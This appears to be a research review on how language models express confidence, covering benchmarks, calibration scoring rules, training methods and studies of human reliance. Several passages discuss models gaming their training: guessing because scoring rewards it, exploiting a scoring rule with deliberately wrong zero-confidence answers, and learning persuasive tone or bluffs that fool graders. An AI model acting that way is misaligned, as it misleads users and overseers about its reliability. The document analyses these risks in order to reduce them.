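Researchers who can see a model's token probabilities can multiply them to get the probability of a whole answer. For an answer made of tokens $t_1$ to $t_n$, given in reply to a question $q$,

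$$P(\text{answer}\mid q)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(t_i\mid q,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

The probability a model assigns to an answer depends on the phrasing as well as on the model's belief. A model that is certain about the capital of France might give "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "It's Paris" 0.4, and anyone who looked only at the first would think it was unsure. Longer answers also tend to get lower probabilities, since a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.99 each multiply to only 0.37. Averaging over the tokens removes the effect of length, but then a year the model is unsure of barely changes the average when the answer also contains dozens of predictable words.

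Another problem arises when models write out their reasoning before answering. Once a model has written "so the total must be 12", it will almost certainly give "12" as its final answer, even if an early step was a guess.

Researchers can estimate any model's confidence by asking it the same question many times, because this method needs only the answers. Suppose a model says that a bridge opened in 1932. If 14 of 20 further answers give the same year, researchers put its confidence at 70%. The method fails if the model always picks the most probable token, because it will then repeat the same answer regardless of its confidence.

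A model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it every time it is asked, and so look certain. If it really is that sure, the estimate of its confidence is right, but the agreement among its answers doesn't show whether they are true.

Researchers can also show the model its answer and ask for the probability that the answer is right. The same false belief can distort this judgment, and the model may only be imitating how confident people usually sound on the subject.

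*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on 99 trivia questions, without training the models for the task. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave an answer and a confidence figure. In a separate request, each model judged the chance that its answer was right, and it then answered the question three more times. The table shows how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones (AUC, where 0.5 is chance).

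| Source of the confidence score | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Figure given with the answer | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Later judgment of the answer | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.77 | 0.79 |

In *Wrong with Confidence*, the hedges that models added without being asked had an AUC of only 0.56. Although the models and questions were different, the gap suggests that models can often give useful information about their confidence when asked for a number but leave most of it out of their ordinary wording.

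Agreement across repeated answers did worst, partly because three repeats allow only four possible scores and partly because models sometimes repeated their errors. DeepSeek Flash gave the same wrong answer in all three repeats for four of its nine errors, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for two of its eight.

A model's stated confidence can also depend on how it is asked. DeepSeek Flash was right 91% of the time, and the confidence levels it gave with its answers were close to that. When it judged the same answers afterwards, its confidence averaged 78%.

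A model's stated confidence also depends on how the request is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked about it again, once for the chance that it was right on a scale from 0 to 100 and once for the chance that it was wrong. The scores moved by four to eight points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed the 80% mark. If an assistant labelled answers above that mark "sure", those answers would gain or lose the label because of how a developer had worded the request.

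All these figures are rough because the two models made only 17 errors between them. Scoring mistakes could also easily have distorted the figures, since a right answer marked wrong looks exactly like overconfidence. Automatic scoring first counted 14 DeepSeek errors, but four of those answers were right and one question had a disputed answer.

### Scoring the match between words and confidence

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced the measure of faithful expression that later work builds on. They score how decisive each claim sounds, from 0 to 1, as the probability a reader would give it based on the wording alone. They then compare this score, $d_i$, with the model's confidence in the claim, $c_i$, and average the gaps over the $n$ claims in the answer:

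$$F=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|d_i-c_i|$$

Suppose a model answers, "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. I think it was finished in 1889." The claims score 1.0 and 0.6 for decisiveness, and the model's confidence in them is 1.0 and 0.9. The gaps are 0 and 0.3, which average 0.15, so the answer scores 0.85. It loses points for hedging a date in which the model had high confidence. Stating a guess as fact would also lose points.

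Google's Gemini Ultra scored how decisive each answer sounded. To measure confidence, the researchers asked each question 20 more times and calculated the share of answers that did not contradict the original. They then averaged the results so that every level of confidence counted equally. Otherwise a model that was usually confident could score well just by always sounding sure.

They tested five models from Google and OpenAI on questions about often obscure subjects (PopQA) and on questions people had typed into a search engine. When told only to answer, none of the models hedged. The researchers then asked the models to hedge when uncertain, with or without examples. The table shows the faithfulness scores of the two largest models.

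| Instruction | Gemini Ultra, PopQA | GPT-4, PopQA | Gemini Ultra, search questions | GPT-4, search questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Hedge when uncertain | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Hedge, with examples | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Yona and colleagues compare these scores with a baseline of 0.5, which a model gets if it always sounds certain. That baseline is too low. A model that said "there's a 50% chance I'm right" about every answer would score

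$$1-\int_0^1 |0.5-c|\,dc = 0.75$$

which beats every result in the experiment, although the wording would tell the user nothing. A faithfulness score therefore needs a second check, of whether the wording becomes surer as confidence rises. The researchers did look at this for two of the best results and found only a weak relationship.

The scores also leave out questions that a model declined to answer (about 10% when the researchers asked for hedges), so a model gets no credit for declining a question it can't answer correctly.

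### Hesitant words in long reasoning

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, applied the measure to the reasoning that models write before they answer. They tested seven models released in 2024 and 2025, none among today's best, on mathematics, science, law, expert-level questions and multi-step puzzles. Most tests had about 1,000 questions.

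They scored each step of the reasoning for decisiveness and estimated the model's confidence in three ways. The first used token probabilities alone. The second combined those probabilities with the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally as it writes) and carried uncertainty forward from earlier steps. For the third, they restarted the reasoning ten times from just before a step and counted how often the model continued consistently.

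The table gives average faithfulness for two of the models. The last column shows how closely the wording of the steps followed confidence, averaged across models. A value of 1 means that steps worded with more certainty always had higher confidence, and 0 means no relationship.

| Confidence estimated from | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B | Wording followed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
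| Hidden states | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Restarted steps | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.16 |

The last column shows that a reader would learn little about the model's confidence in a step from its tone, even though the faithfulness scores look respectable. The scores can be this high because Gani and colleagues averaged only over the range of confidence that a model used. If that range runs from 0.6 to 0.9, a model can score well by always sounding about 75% sure.

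The estimates of confidence disagree, so a model may have no single level of confidence for its words to match. For whole pieces of reasoning, decisiveness was fairly closely related to token probabilities (0.63) but hardly at all to agreement between restarted steps (0.10). The closer relation may also arise because token probabilities and decisiveness both depend on the surface of the text. It is probably safest for developers to trust a finding about faithfulness only if several estimates support it.

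A model's words can match its confidence and still mislead if that confidence is too high. On the expert-level questions, DeepSeek-R1-8B's steps averaged 0.68 for decisiveness, and the three estimates of its confidence lay between 0.65 and 0.73. Both were far too high, since only 6% of its final answers were right. Some steps were presumably sound even where the final answer was wrong, which would explain part of the gap.

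Training a model to reason at length made faithfulness worse. Gani and colleagues compared the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B with one trained on examples of long reasoning. On graduate-level questions, faithfulness fell from 0.88 to 0.64. Decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while confidence estimated from hidden states rose slightly, from 0.91 to 0.93. The trained version questioned and corrected itself more, probably because its training examples often did the same. Someone who reads "wait, let me check that" as a sign of doubt may therefore be mistaking a learned style for uncertainty.

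Instructions didn't fix this. Prompts that had made other models more faithful left the average score almost unchanged here, though they did improve accuracy.

### How often do models guess?

Models can also express doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge across many subjects. It reports what it calls a hallucination rate:

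$$\text{rate}=\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{abstentions}}$$

The rate is calculated only from the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model answered half of those questions wrongly and declined the rest, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported the rate as 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

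The next table converts the October rates into shares of all questions. The figures for Opus 5.5 follow from its overall score, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

| Model | Rate | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% | 79% |

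Out of every 100 questions, Opus 5.5 got about seven more right than Carbon and about 13 more wrong. A user who can check answers quickly may prefer Opus 5.5 on such questions, but one who can't would be safer with Carbon. If GPT-6.2 Astra got 65% of questions right and answered 59% of the rest wrongly, it would be wrong on about 21% of all questions.

A model can have a low rate without knowing much, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On a September 2026 leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

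The version of the test also matters. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon on the previous version. A month later, Argon's rate on the updated version was 4%.

The models also ran at different effort settings, which control how much they reason before answering. The Google models ran at "high" and the others at "max". These labels don't reliably indicate how much work a model does. Across the company's September tests, Argon at "high" wrote more than twice as much per task as GPT-6 Astra at "max". People who use an assistant at a lower setting may see a different rate.

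A wrong answer counts the same whether the model had high or low confidence in it. If the model had little confidence and answered anyway, its words didn't match its confidence, and a developer could try to make it decline more often. If it was confident, its words matched its confidence but the confidence was misplaced, which is harder to fix by changing how the model talks. Telling these cases apart would take an estimate of the model's confidence in each wrong answer.

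### Do health answers overstate thin evidence?

A model can be confident in a claim that rests on weak evidence. If hundreds of websites repeat that a supplement helps people sleep, a model may give that answer every time and look certain by every measure above. None of those measures would show that the only trials were small and badly run.

McNeil (2026) argues in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?* that assistants often overstate the evidence on everyday questions about diet, supplements and minor treatments. McNeil has some stake in the argument, having founded Metafact in 2018 because search engines left people to weigh health evidence for themselves. The essay relies mainly on two pieces of research.

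One study examined 1,567 treatments in a random sample of reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical trials. About 10% had high-certainty evidence for their main outcome, 30% moderate, 34% low and 24% very low. McNeil concludes that language models fail on the 90% without high-certainty evidence. This goes too far, because a moderate rating means the true effect is probably close to the estimate. People also don't ask about a random sample of treatments, and some everyday questions have well-established answers.

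In the other study, researchers asked five free chatbots 50 health questions each in 2025. About a quarter of the answers on vaccines and cancer were problematic, compared with about two-thirds on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Across all 250 responses, the chatbots declined to answer only twice.

But every question had a clear, evidence-based answer, and the researchers worded each question to push the chatbot towards a wrong one. They were testing whether chatbots resist misleading suggestions, not whether they overstate thin evidence. The fact that there were only two refusals doesn't show overconfidence either, because declining a question with a clear answer would have been a mistake. McNeil doubts that newer models would do much better but reports no test of them.

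The claim is plausible, but neither study tests it. A direct test would ask current models about treatments at each level of certainty in the evidence and score how decisive the answers sound. If a model recommends a treatment backed by very weak evidence as firmly as one backed by strong evidence, it overstates what researchers know. The test should also record whether the answer mentions the quality of the evidence.

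### What short factual tests miss

In most of these tests, the model answers with one fact, such as a name or a year. But people often want a page of explanation, which may contain 20 claims. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the whole page has only a 36% chance of being right. A general caveat at the end would almost certainly be true, but it wouldn't help readers choose which claims to check.

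It may help if models attach a numerical confidence to each claim. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for each claim. There was enough evidence to judge 88 of the 100 claims, and five of those were wrong. The wrong claims had an average confidence of 83%, compared with 92% for the right ones. Right claims mostly got higher confidence than wrong ones, but a reader who sees 83% may not bother to check. With only five errors, the averages could easily be different in a larger test.

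Larger tests of long answers usually need a model to mark them, and the model can also make mistakes. In the biography test, Claude Sonnet 5 marked 20 claims as contradicted by Wikipedia. The researchers read all 20 and overturned 15 of the verdicts.

Repeated answers are also harder to interpret when they are long. Two itineraries for a weekend in Rome can differ completely and both be good, so the differences may reflect the range of good options rather than the model's uncertainty.

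Advice often has no correct answer to check it against. Yona and colleagues tried to use only questions with a single right answer, and Meyer and colleagues left out subjective advice and facts that change over time. Suppose someone asks whether to accept a job in Leeds. An assistant could be accurate and properly confident about the salary, rent and commute without mentioning that the company laid off a third of its staff last year. Every claim would pass a test of faithful expression, but the person could still make a bad decision.

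For advice like this, the user also needs to know how easily the recommendation could change. An assistant that says "I'd take it, unless the rent is above £1,200 or they won't put the hybrid working in writing" tells the person what to find out before signing. Scoring each claim would not show whether an assistant had done this.

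## How can a model be trained to state its confidence accurately?

Models often sound surer than they should because their training rewards it. Some errors come from the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, because many facts follow no pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives a lower limit for such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

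Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know something, but that training often fails to do so. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues blame models' guessing on the way developers score answers. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing a date correctly. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing therefore scores higher on average, however small the chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined scored answers this way. The tenth rates replies from 1 to 10, but it may still give "I don't know" a lower mark than a passable answer containing an invented fact.

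Developers also use right-or-wrong scoring in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model answers many questions, a program scores the answers, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. A lucky guess scores as high as a well-founded answer, so the model learns to guess.

### Raters mark hedges down

A program can't easily check a reply in ordinary conversation the way it can check the answer to a maths problem, so developers ask people which of two replies they prefer. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these preferences, and then train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

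*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examines four collections of rated texts for expressions of certainty and doubt. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the rejected texts and 4.5% of the preferred ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm sure" were also slightly more common in rejected texts. Raters liked plain statements best. The differences are small, and some hedged replies may have been rejected because their content was worse.

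A reward model trained on these collections had a much stronger bias. For replies to questions about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In a separate experiment, 25 participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, so rewarding a model for plain statements rewards it for sounding sure.

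In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a random score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when human raters had originally rejected the answer. They also found that models trained on preferences mostly gave confidence scores near the top of the scale, while earlier versions used a wider range.

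### Making wrong answers cost something

If a wrong answer costs points, guessing no longer always pays. Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, where $t$ is the confidence a model should have before it answers. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering beats abstaining when

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0$$

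Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t)>(1-p)t$. The term $pt$ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves $p>t$.

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. With a 60% chance, it would lose 0.6 points, so it should say "I don't know". (The September 2025 version of the paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

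The size of the penalty can change which model scores highest. Artificial Analysis's overall score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%. In its October 2026 results, Claude Opus 5.5 is well ahead of Gemini 4 Argon on accuracy alone. With a penalty of 9, which sets the threshold at 90%, Argon would get about 30 points per 100 questions and Opus 5.5 would score far below zero.

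That comparison would be unfair to a model that didn't know the penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore want every question to include the threshold, so that one model can answer freely when mistakes do little harm and hold back when they are serious. Testers could then repeat the questions at several thresholds and check whether the model declines the right ones. They also want developers to build these penalties into the tests they already compete on, because a separate test of honesty would have little influence if most other tests still rewarded guessing.

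*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea in training by rewarding models for saying "I don't know". Across several models and datasets, a moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward determines how confident a model should be before it answers. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and abstention 0.3, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 30%. An abstention reward close to 1 would teach it to decline almost everything.

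Abstention requires the developer to choose one confidence threshold for many users, even though an answer with a 60% chance of being right may be fine for a pub quiz but dangerous in a pharmacy. If the model gives the answer and says it is 60% sure, each user can decide whether that is enough.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The outcome $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the reward is

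$$R=a-(q-a)^2$$

The squared gap is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-\bigl[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\bigr]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals the probability of being right $p$, and then it equals $p^2$. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. Its expected reward is 0.49 if it states 70% confidence, 0.40 if it states 100%, and 0.45 if it states 50%. Greater accuracy also increases the reward. If the model's chance of being right rises to 80% and it states 80% confidence, its expected reward is 0.64.

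The reward for correctness is necessary. If training rewarded only a small gap between confidence and outcome, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, doing this earns nothing, and an honest answer with any chance of being right earns more on average.

Not every proper scoring rule works here. A common alternative, the logarithmic score, would change the expected reward for honest confidence to

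$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

An answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would get zero, so the model would do better to give that. The same is true whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. Giving more weight to correctness would lower that threshold, but never quite to zero. The Brier score avoids the problem because its penalty has an upper limit.

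### What the calibration reward achieved

Damani and colleagues tested their reward by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that many questions were hard or impossible to answer with certainty. The table compares the resulting model with the untrained model and with one rewarded only for correct answers, on these questions and on six other tests covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. A lower calibration error (ECE) is better, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

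| Training | Right, trained subject | ECE | AUC | Right, other tests | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have if it claimed 100% confidence in every answer. With the calibration reward, it was almost as accurate and its stated confidence was informative.

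Prompting for more care helped much less than training with the calibration reward. When the researchers told the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip that analysis.

Results in mathematics were more mixed. The calibration reward cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged, but a second model trained only to judge the answers was better at telling right from wrong (an AUC of 0.78 against 0.67). Showing the first model 500 written examples of how to analyse uncertainty beforehand let it match the second, but its accuracy on other subjects then fell to 43.8%, below the 47.8% it had before any training.

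### Other ways to train the number

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use the Brier score without reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, and the method then looks at the probability $w_i$ that it would write each percentage $i$ from 0 to 100. Training adjusts these probabilities to reduce

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i\left(a-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

where $a$ is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer like this is right two-thirds of the time, the expected total is lowest when the model always writes 67%. Nobody has to tell the model that 67% is the correct confidence, because it follows from many answers marked right or wrong.

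The researchers trained three small models on one set of questions and tested them on five. The average calibration error fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for a Llama model and from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen. After learning to give percentages, the models could also describe their confidence as high, medium or low, and these labels separated right answers from wrong ones better than the labels from models trained with competing methods.

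*RL-ARC* (October 2026) extends the calibration reward to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, using the confidence it states there as well as the confidence it gives at the end. Including the reasoning is sensible because Gani and colleagues found that the tone of a reasoning step was a poor guide to how confident the model was in it.

### Training on what a listener believes

A model can learn to give accurate percentages and still mislead people through its tone or details that make it sound like an expert. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) therefore trained models on how a listener would react to the whole reply.

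They had a small model, Mistral-7B, write ten replies to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second copy of the model played the listener and estimated how likely it was to accept each reply. The researchers blanked out the answer itself, so that the listener would judge the wording instead of relying on its own knowledge. They then ranked the replies by what the listener did:

| Listener's reaction | Rank |
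|---|---|
| Accepts a right answer, or rejects a wrong one | Best |
| Rejects a right answer | Worse |
| Accepts a wrong answer | Worst |

Training made the model more likely to write the higher-ranked reply in each pair. Correct replies ranked higher when they sounded sure, and wrong ones ranked higher when they hedged. Under this ranking, misleading someone is worse than losing a correct answer. The researchers acknowledge that this may not suit uses in which helpfulness matters more than safety.

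The researchers then tested the trained model on people. Five online workers accepted or rejected answers to 100 trivia questions. The workers were told the answers came from a teammate, and the researchers left out questions the workers knew the answer to. Before training, the workers accepted 31 of 37 right answers and 32 of the 42 other replies. After training, they accepted 30 of 37 right answers but only 17 of the 41 other replies.

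This is close to what an assistant should achieve, although five people are too few to represent the public. Some of the improvement probably came from the model declining to answer. In automatic tests, it declined about 25% of questions after training, up from under 1% before, even though none of its training examples showed it how to decline.

### Training whole paragraphs

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to longer texts, which contain many claims. The paper calls a text well calibrated if it lets readers make well-calibrated forecasts about related questions. For instance, a doctor who reads an assistant's notes on a patient should be able to judge how likely each diagnosis is.

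The researchers first had Llama 2 7B write many paragraphs on the same topic and another model combine them into one. If 90% of the paragraphs named the same band as the answer to a music question, the combined paragraph would express about 90% confidence in that answer. They then trained Llama to write such combined paragraphs directly.

In the second step, a simulated reader saw a new paragraph and a question about its topic, and divided its probability among possible answers. Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer. A paragraph that led the reader to put 80% on the right answer received a reward of $\ln 0.8$, or about −0.22, while one that led the reader to put only 5% there received about −3.0.

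The logarithmic score is safe here because it depends on the probability the reader gives to the truth. If Llama deliberately wrote something false, the reader would give the truth a lower probability and the reward would fall. Damani's method scores the model's confidence only against whether its own answer is right, so a model that knowingly gives a false answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect score.

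People who read the paragraphs made better-calibrated forecasts than people who read text from a version of Llama trained only to be factual, and their forecasts were about as accurate. The improvement carried over to science and biomedical questions and to biographies of 500 people, though these tests used simulated readers. GPT-4 had far more knowledge than Llama, but readers' forecasts were about equally well calibrated with either model, which suggests that even a model with limited knowledge can be trained to express uncertainty.

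In the biographies, the trained model also made fewer false claims than the version trained to be factual. Band and colleagues attribute this partly to its less precise claims, which are easier to get right. "Worked in motor racing" is more likely to be true than a job title and a year, but less useful to someone who needs the details. A developer who rewards only accuracy and calibration may therefore get texts that say very little.

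### Does the training carry over to new subjects?

Calibration often gets worse on subjects outside the training. In the experiments by Damani and colleagues, the calibration error rose from 0.03 on familiar questions to 0.21 on the other tests. On those tests, when their model gave different answers to the same question, its confidence in them could add up to more than 100%, although only one could be right. The Llama model trained by Li and colleagues had an error of 0.04 on the kind of questions it had trained on and 0.20 on questions about common misconceptions.

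An average error of 0.21 could mean that a model says 90% when it is right 69% of the time. Users wouldn't be able to tell when they had moved from a subject where the model's stated confidence was reliable to one where it wasn't. Developers could train on a wider range of subjects, but they can't cover every question people ask.

Nearly all of these experiments used models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are small by today's standards. Newer models may need less training to state their confidence as a number, since some already give informative figures when asked. Training models to express confidence in ordinary words may now be more useful than training them to give percentages.

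### Questions without an answer key

The calibration reward, ConfTuner and both listener-based methods need to know which answers are right. Leng and colleagues offer two methods that don't. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that raters liked and low confidence on those they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and removes the confidence $s$, between 0 and 1, from the reply before scoring it. If the reply without its confidence scores $\hat r$ and recent replies have averaged $\bar r$, the assistant receives

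$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points for a reply that scores one point above average and subtracts 0.8 points for one that scores a point below.

On a test of common-sense questions, the second method reduced a Llama model's calibration error from 0.17 to 0.05 with no loss of accuracy. But the model mainly learned to state lower confidence overall. Its AUC, which measures how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, stayed at 0.58.

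The formula also has a weakness that the Brier score avoids. The reward is linear in $s$, so a model earns the most by claiming 100% if it expects its reply to be even slightly better than average, and 0% if it expects slightly worse. Longer training might push models towards these extremes.

A more basic problem is that the method ties confidence to what raters like. If raters prefer a fluent false answer to an awkward true one, the model learns to state the false answer confidently. This is most likely on questions that raters can't check, where users also most need the model to state its doubt accurately.

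Answer keys can be wrong too. If a model gives the right answer with 95% confidence but the key marks it wrong, the model gets a calibration reward of −0.90. After enough such cases, it would learn to state lower confidence on questions where its answers are more accurate than the key. Reviewers have found errors in expert-written physics questions, which suggests that this could matter for strong models.

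Developers can train a model on forecasts about elections or the weather and score them once the result is known. Advice, such as whether to accept a job, may never have a known right answer to score against. The model could learn to state its confidence accurately on the facts behind the advice, but none of these experiments shows that its confidence in the recommendation would then be accurate.

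### Simulated listeners and the risk of persuasion

Training needs far more reactions than researchers can collect from people, so both listener-based methods use software to simulate the listener. People don't always react as the software does. In automatic tests of LACIE, the simulated listener accepted 76% of right answers from the original Mistral model and only 55% after training. Human listeners accepted almost as many right answers after training as before. The simulation overstated the harm here, but another simulation could just as easily miss one.

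The simulated readers used by Band and colleagues agreed closely with people, perhaps because many of the paragraphs contained percentages, which leave little to interpret. The researchers say that ambiguous wording needs more study. In the tests described earlier, models read "possible" as a higher probability than people did. An assistant trained with simulated readers could therefore learn to say "possible" when it means an even chance, leaving people with too little confidence in the claim.

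Rewarding a model for being trusted would be worse. If it earned a point whenever a listener accepted its answer, it would score the same whether a convincing answer was right or wrong, and it would learn to persuade. Training on users' approval comes close to this, because users can approve of a wrong answer without knowing it is wrong. LACIE avoids this problem by giving its lowest rank to wrong answers that the listener accepts.

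Even so, LACIE changed how the model tried to convince people. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the trained model answered correctly, claimed 100% confidence and gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its reason. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues note that its confident replies often stressed how easy the question was, which may win acceptance but annoy users. This tone gives the reader no evidence. It is useful only if the model uses it only for right answers, and on an unfamiliar subject the model might use it for wrong ones.

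The risk grows if the grader can also be fooled. Kalai and colleagues note that several popular tests use language models to mark answers, and that these models sometimes mark a wrong answer as correct when it is a convincing bluff. A ranking like LACIE's would then reward the bluff, because both the grader and the listener had accepted it. LACIE itself checked answers against a fixed list, so their tone could not affect the grading. Where no such check exists, as with much personal advice, a developer who rewards an assistant for being believed cannot tell whether it is becoming more reliable or more persuasive.

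## How can we test whether trust in an assistant is justified?

To find out whether an assistant has become more reliable or only more persuasive, its developer has to observe people using its answers. The test has to measure whether people follow right answers and reject or check wrong ones, and whether they make better decisions than they would alone. A calibration score doesn't measure how people respond to answers, and a trust rating doesn't record whether the answers they trusted were right.

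### What trust ratings miss

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues had about 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answers. For half the participants, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict.

Average trust in the AI was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlights and 4.40 with them. A developer who looked only at these ratings would miss a difference in how people used the AI's advice. When people had started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 39% of the time with highlights and 30% without, a difference that was only just statistically significant. People stuck to a right answer against wrong advice about as often in both groups (69% and 72%).

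In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, different displays of uncertainty affected how often people agreed with the AI and checked its answers, but people's ratings of it did not differ reliably between displays.

### What to measure instead

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Reliance on right answers | Share of the right answers that people follow |
| Reliance on wrong answers | Share of the wrong answers that people follow |
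| Calibration of perceived confidence | People's estimates that each answer is right, compared with how often it is |
| Checking | Share of right and of wrong answers that people check, and the time this takes |
| Decision quality | Share of final decisions that are right, compared with a group without the AI |
| Trust over time | Repeated ratings of the assistant, compared with its actual record |

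If someone already knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia and the AI agrees, the match shows nothing about reliance. Schemmer and colleagues therefore count only cases in which the person and the AI start with different answers and one of them is right:

$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{switches to the AI's right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong and the AI right}}$$

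$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{right answers kept}}{\text{cases where the person was right and the AI wrong}}$$

A perfect score is 1 on both. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

These measures require people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, but in ordinary use people often ask an assistant because they have no answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing people who use the AI with a separate group who don't. This comparison shows how people would have done on average without the AI, but not which individuals the AI helped or misled.

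Testers also can't tell from final answers whether someone considered the advice before accepting it or accepted it blindly, as *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out. It helps to record whether people checked the advice, but testers should log what people do as well as ask them. In the study by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw no uncertainty information said they had used the internet for about half of the questions. The logs recorded searches for about a third, although some people may have searched in another window.

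Checking doesn't always work, either. One participant in that study said they had checked the information carefully and were very confident, but they got only half the answers right.

### One hundred answers

In this invented example, an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. If it hedges none of them, users follow 90% of the answers. If it hedges all of them, users follow 60%. If it hedges only 15 of its wrong answers and 10 of its right ones, users follow 40% of the hedged answers and 90% of the others. The bottom row assumes that users look up whatever they don't follow and find the right answer 70% of the time.

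| | No hedges | Hedge on everything | Selective hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers followed | 90 | 60 | 77.5 |
| Right answers followed, out of 80 | 72 | 48 | 67 |
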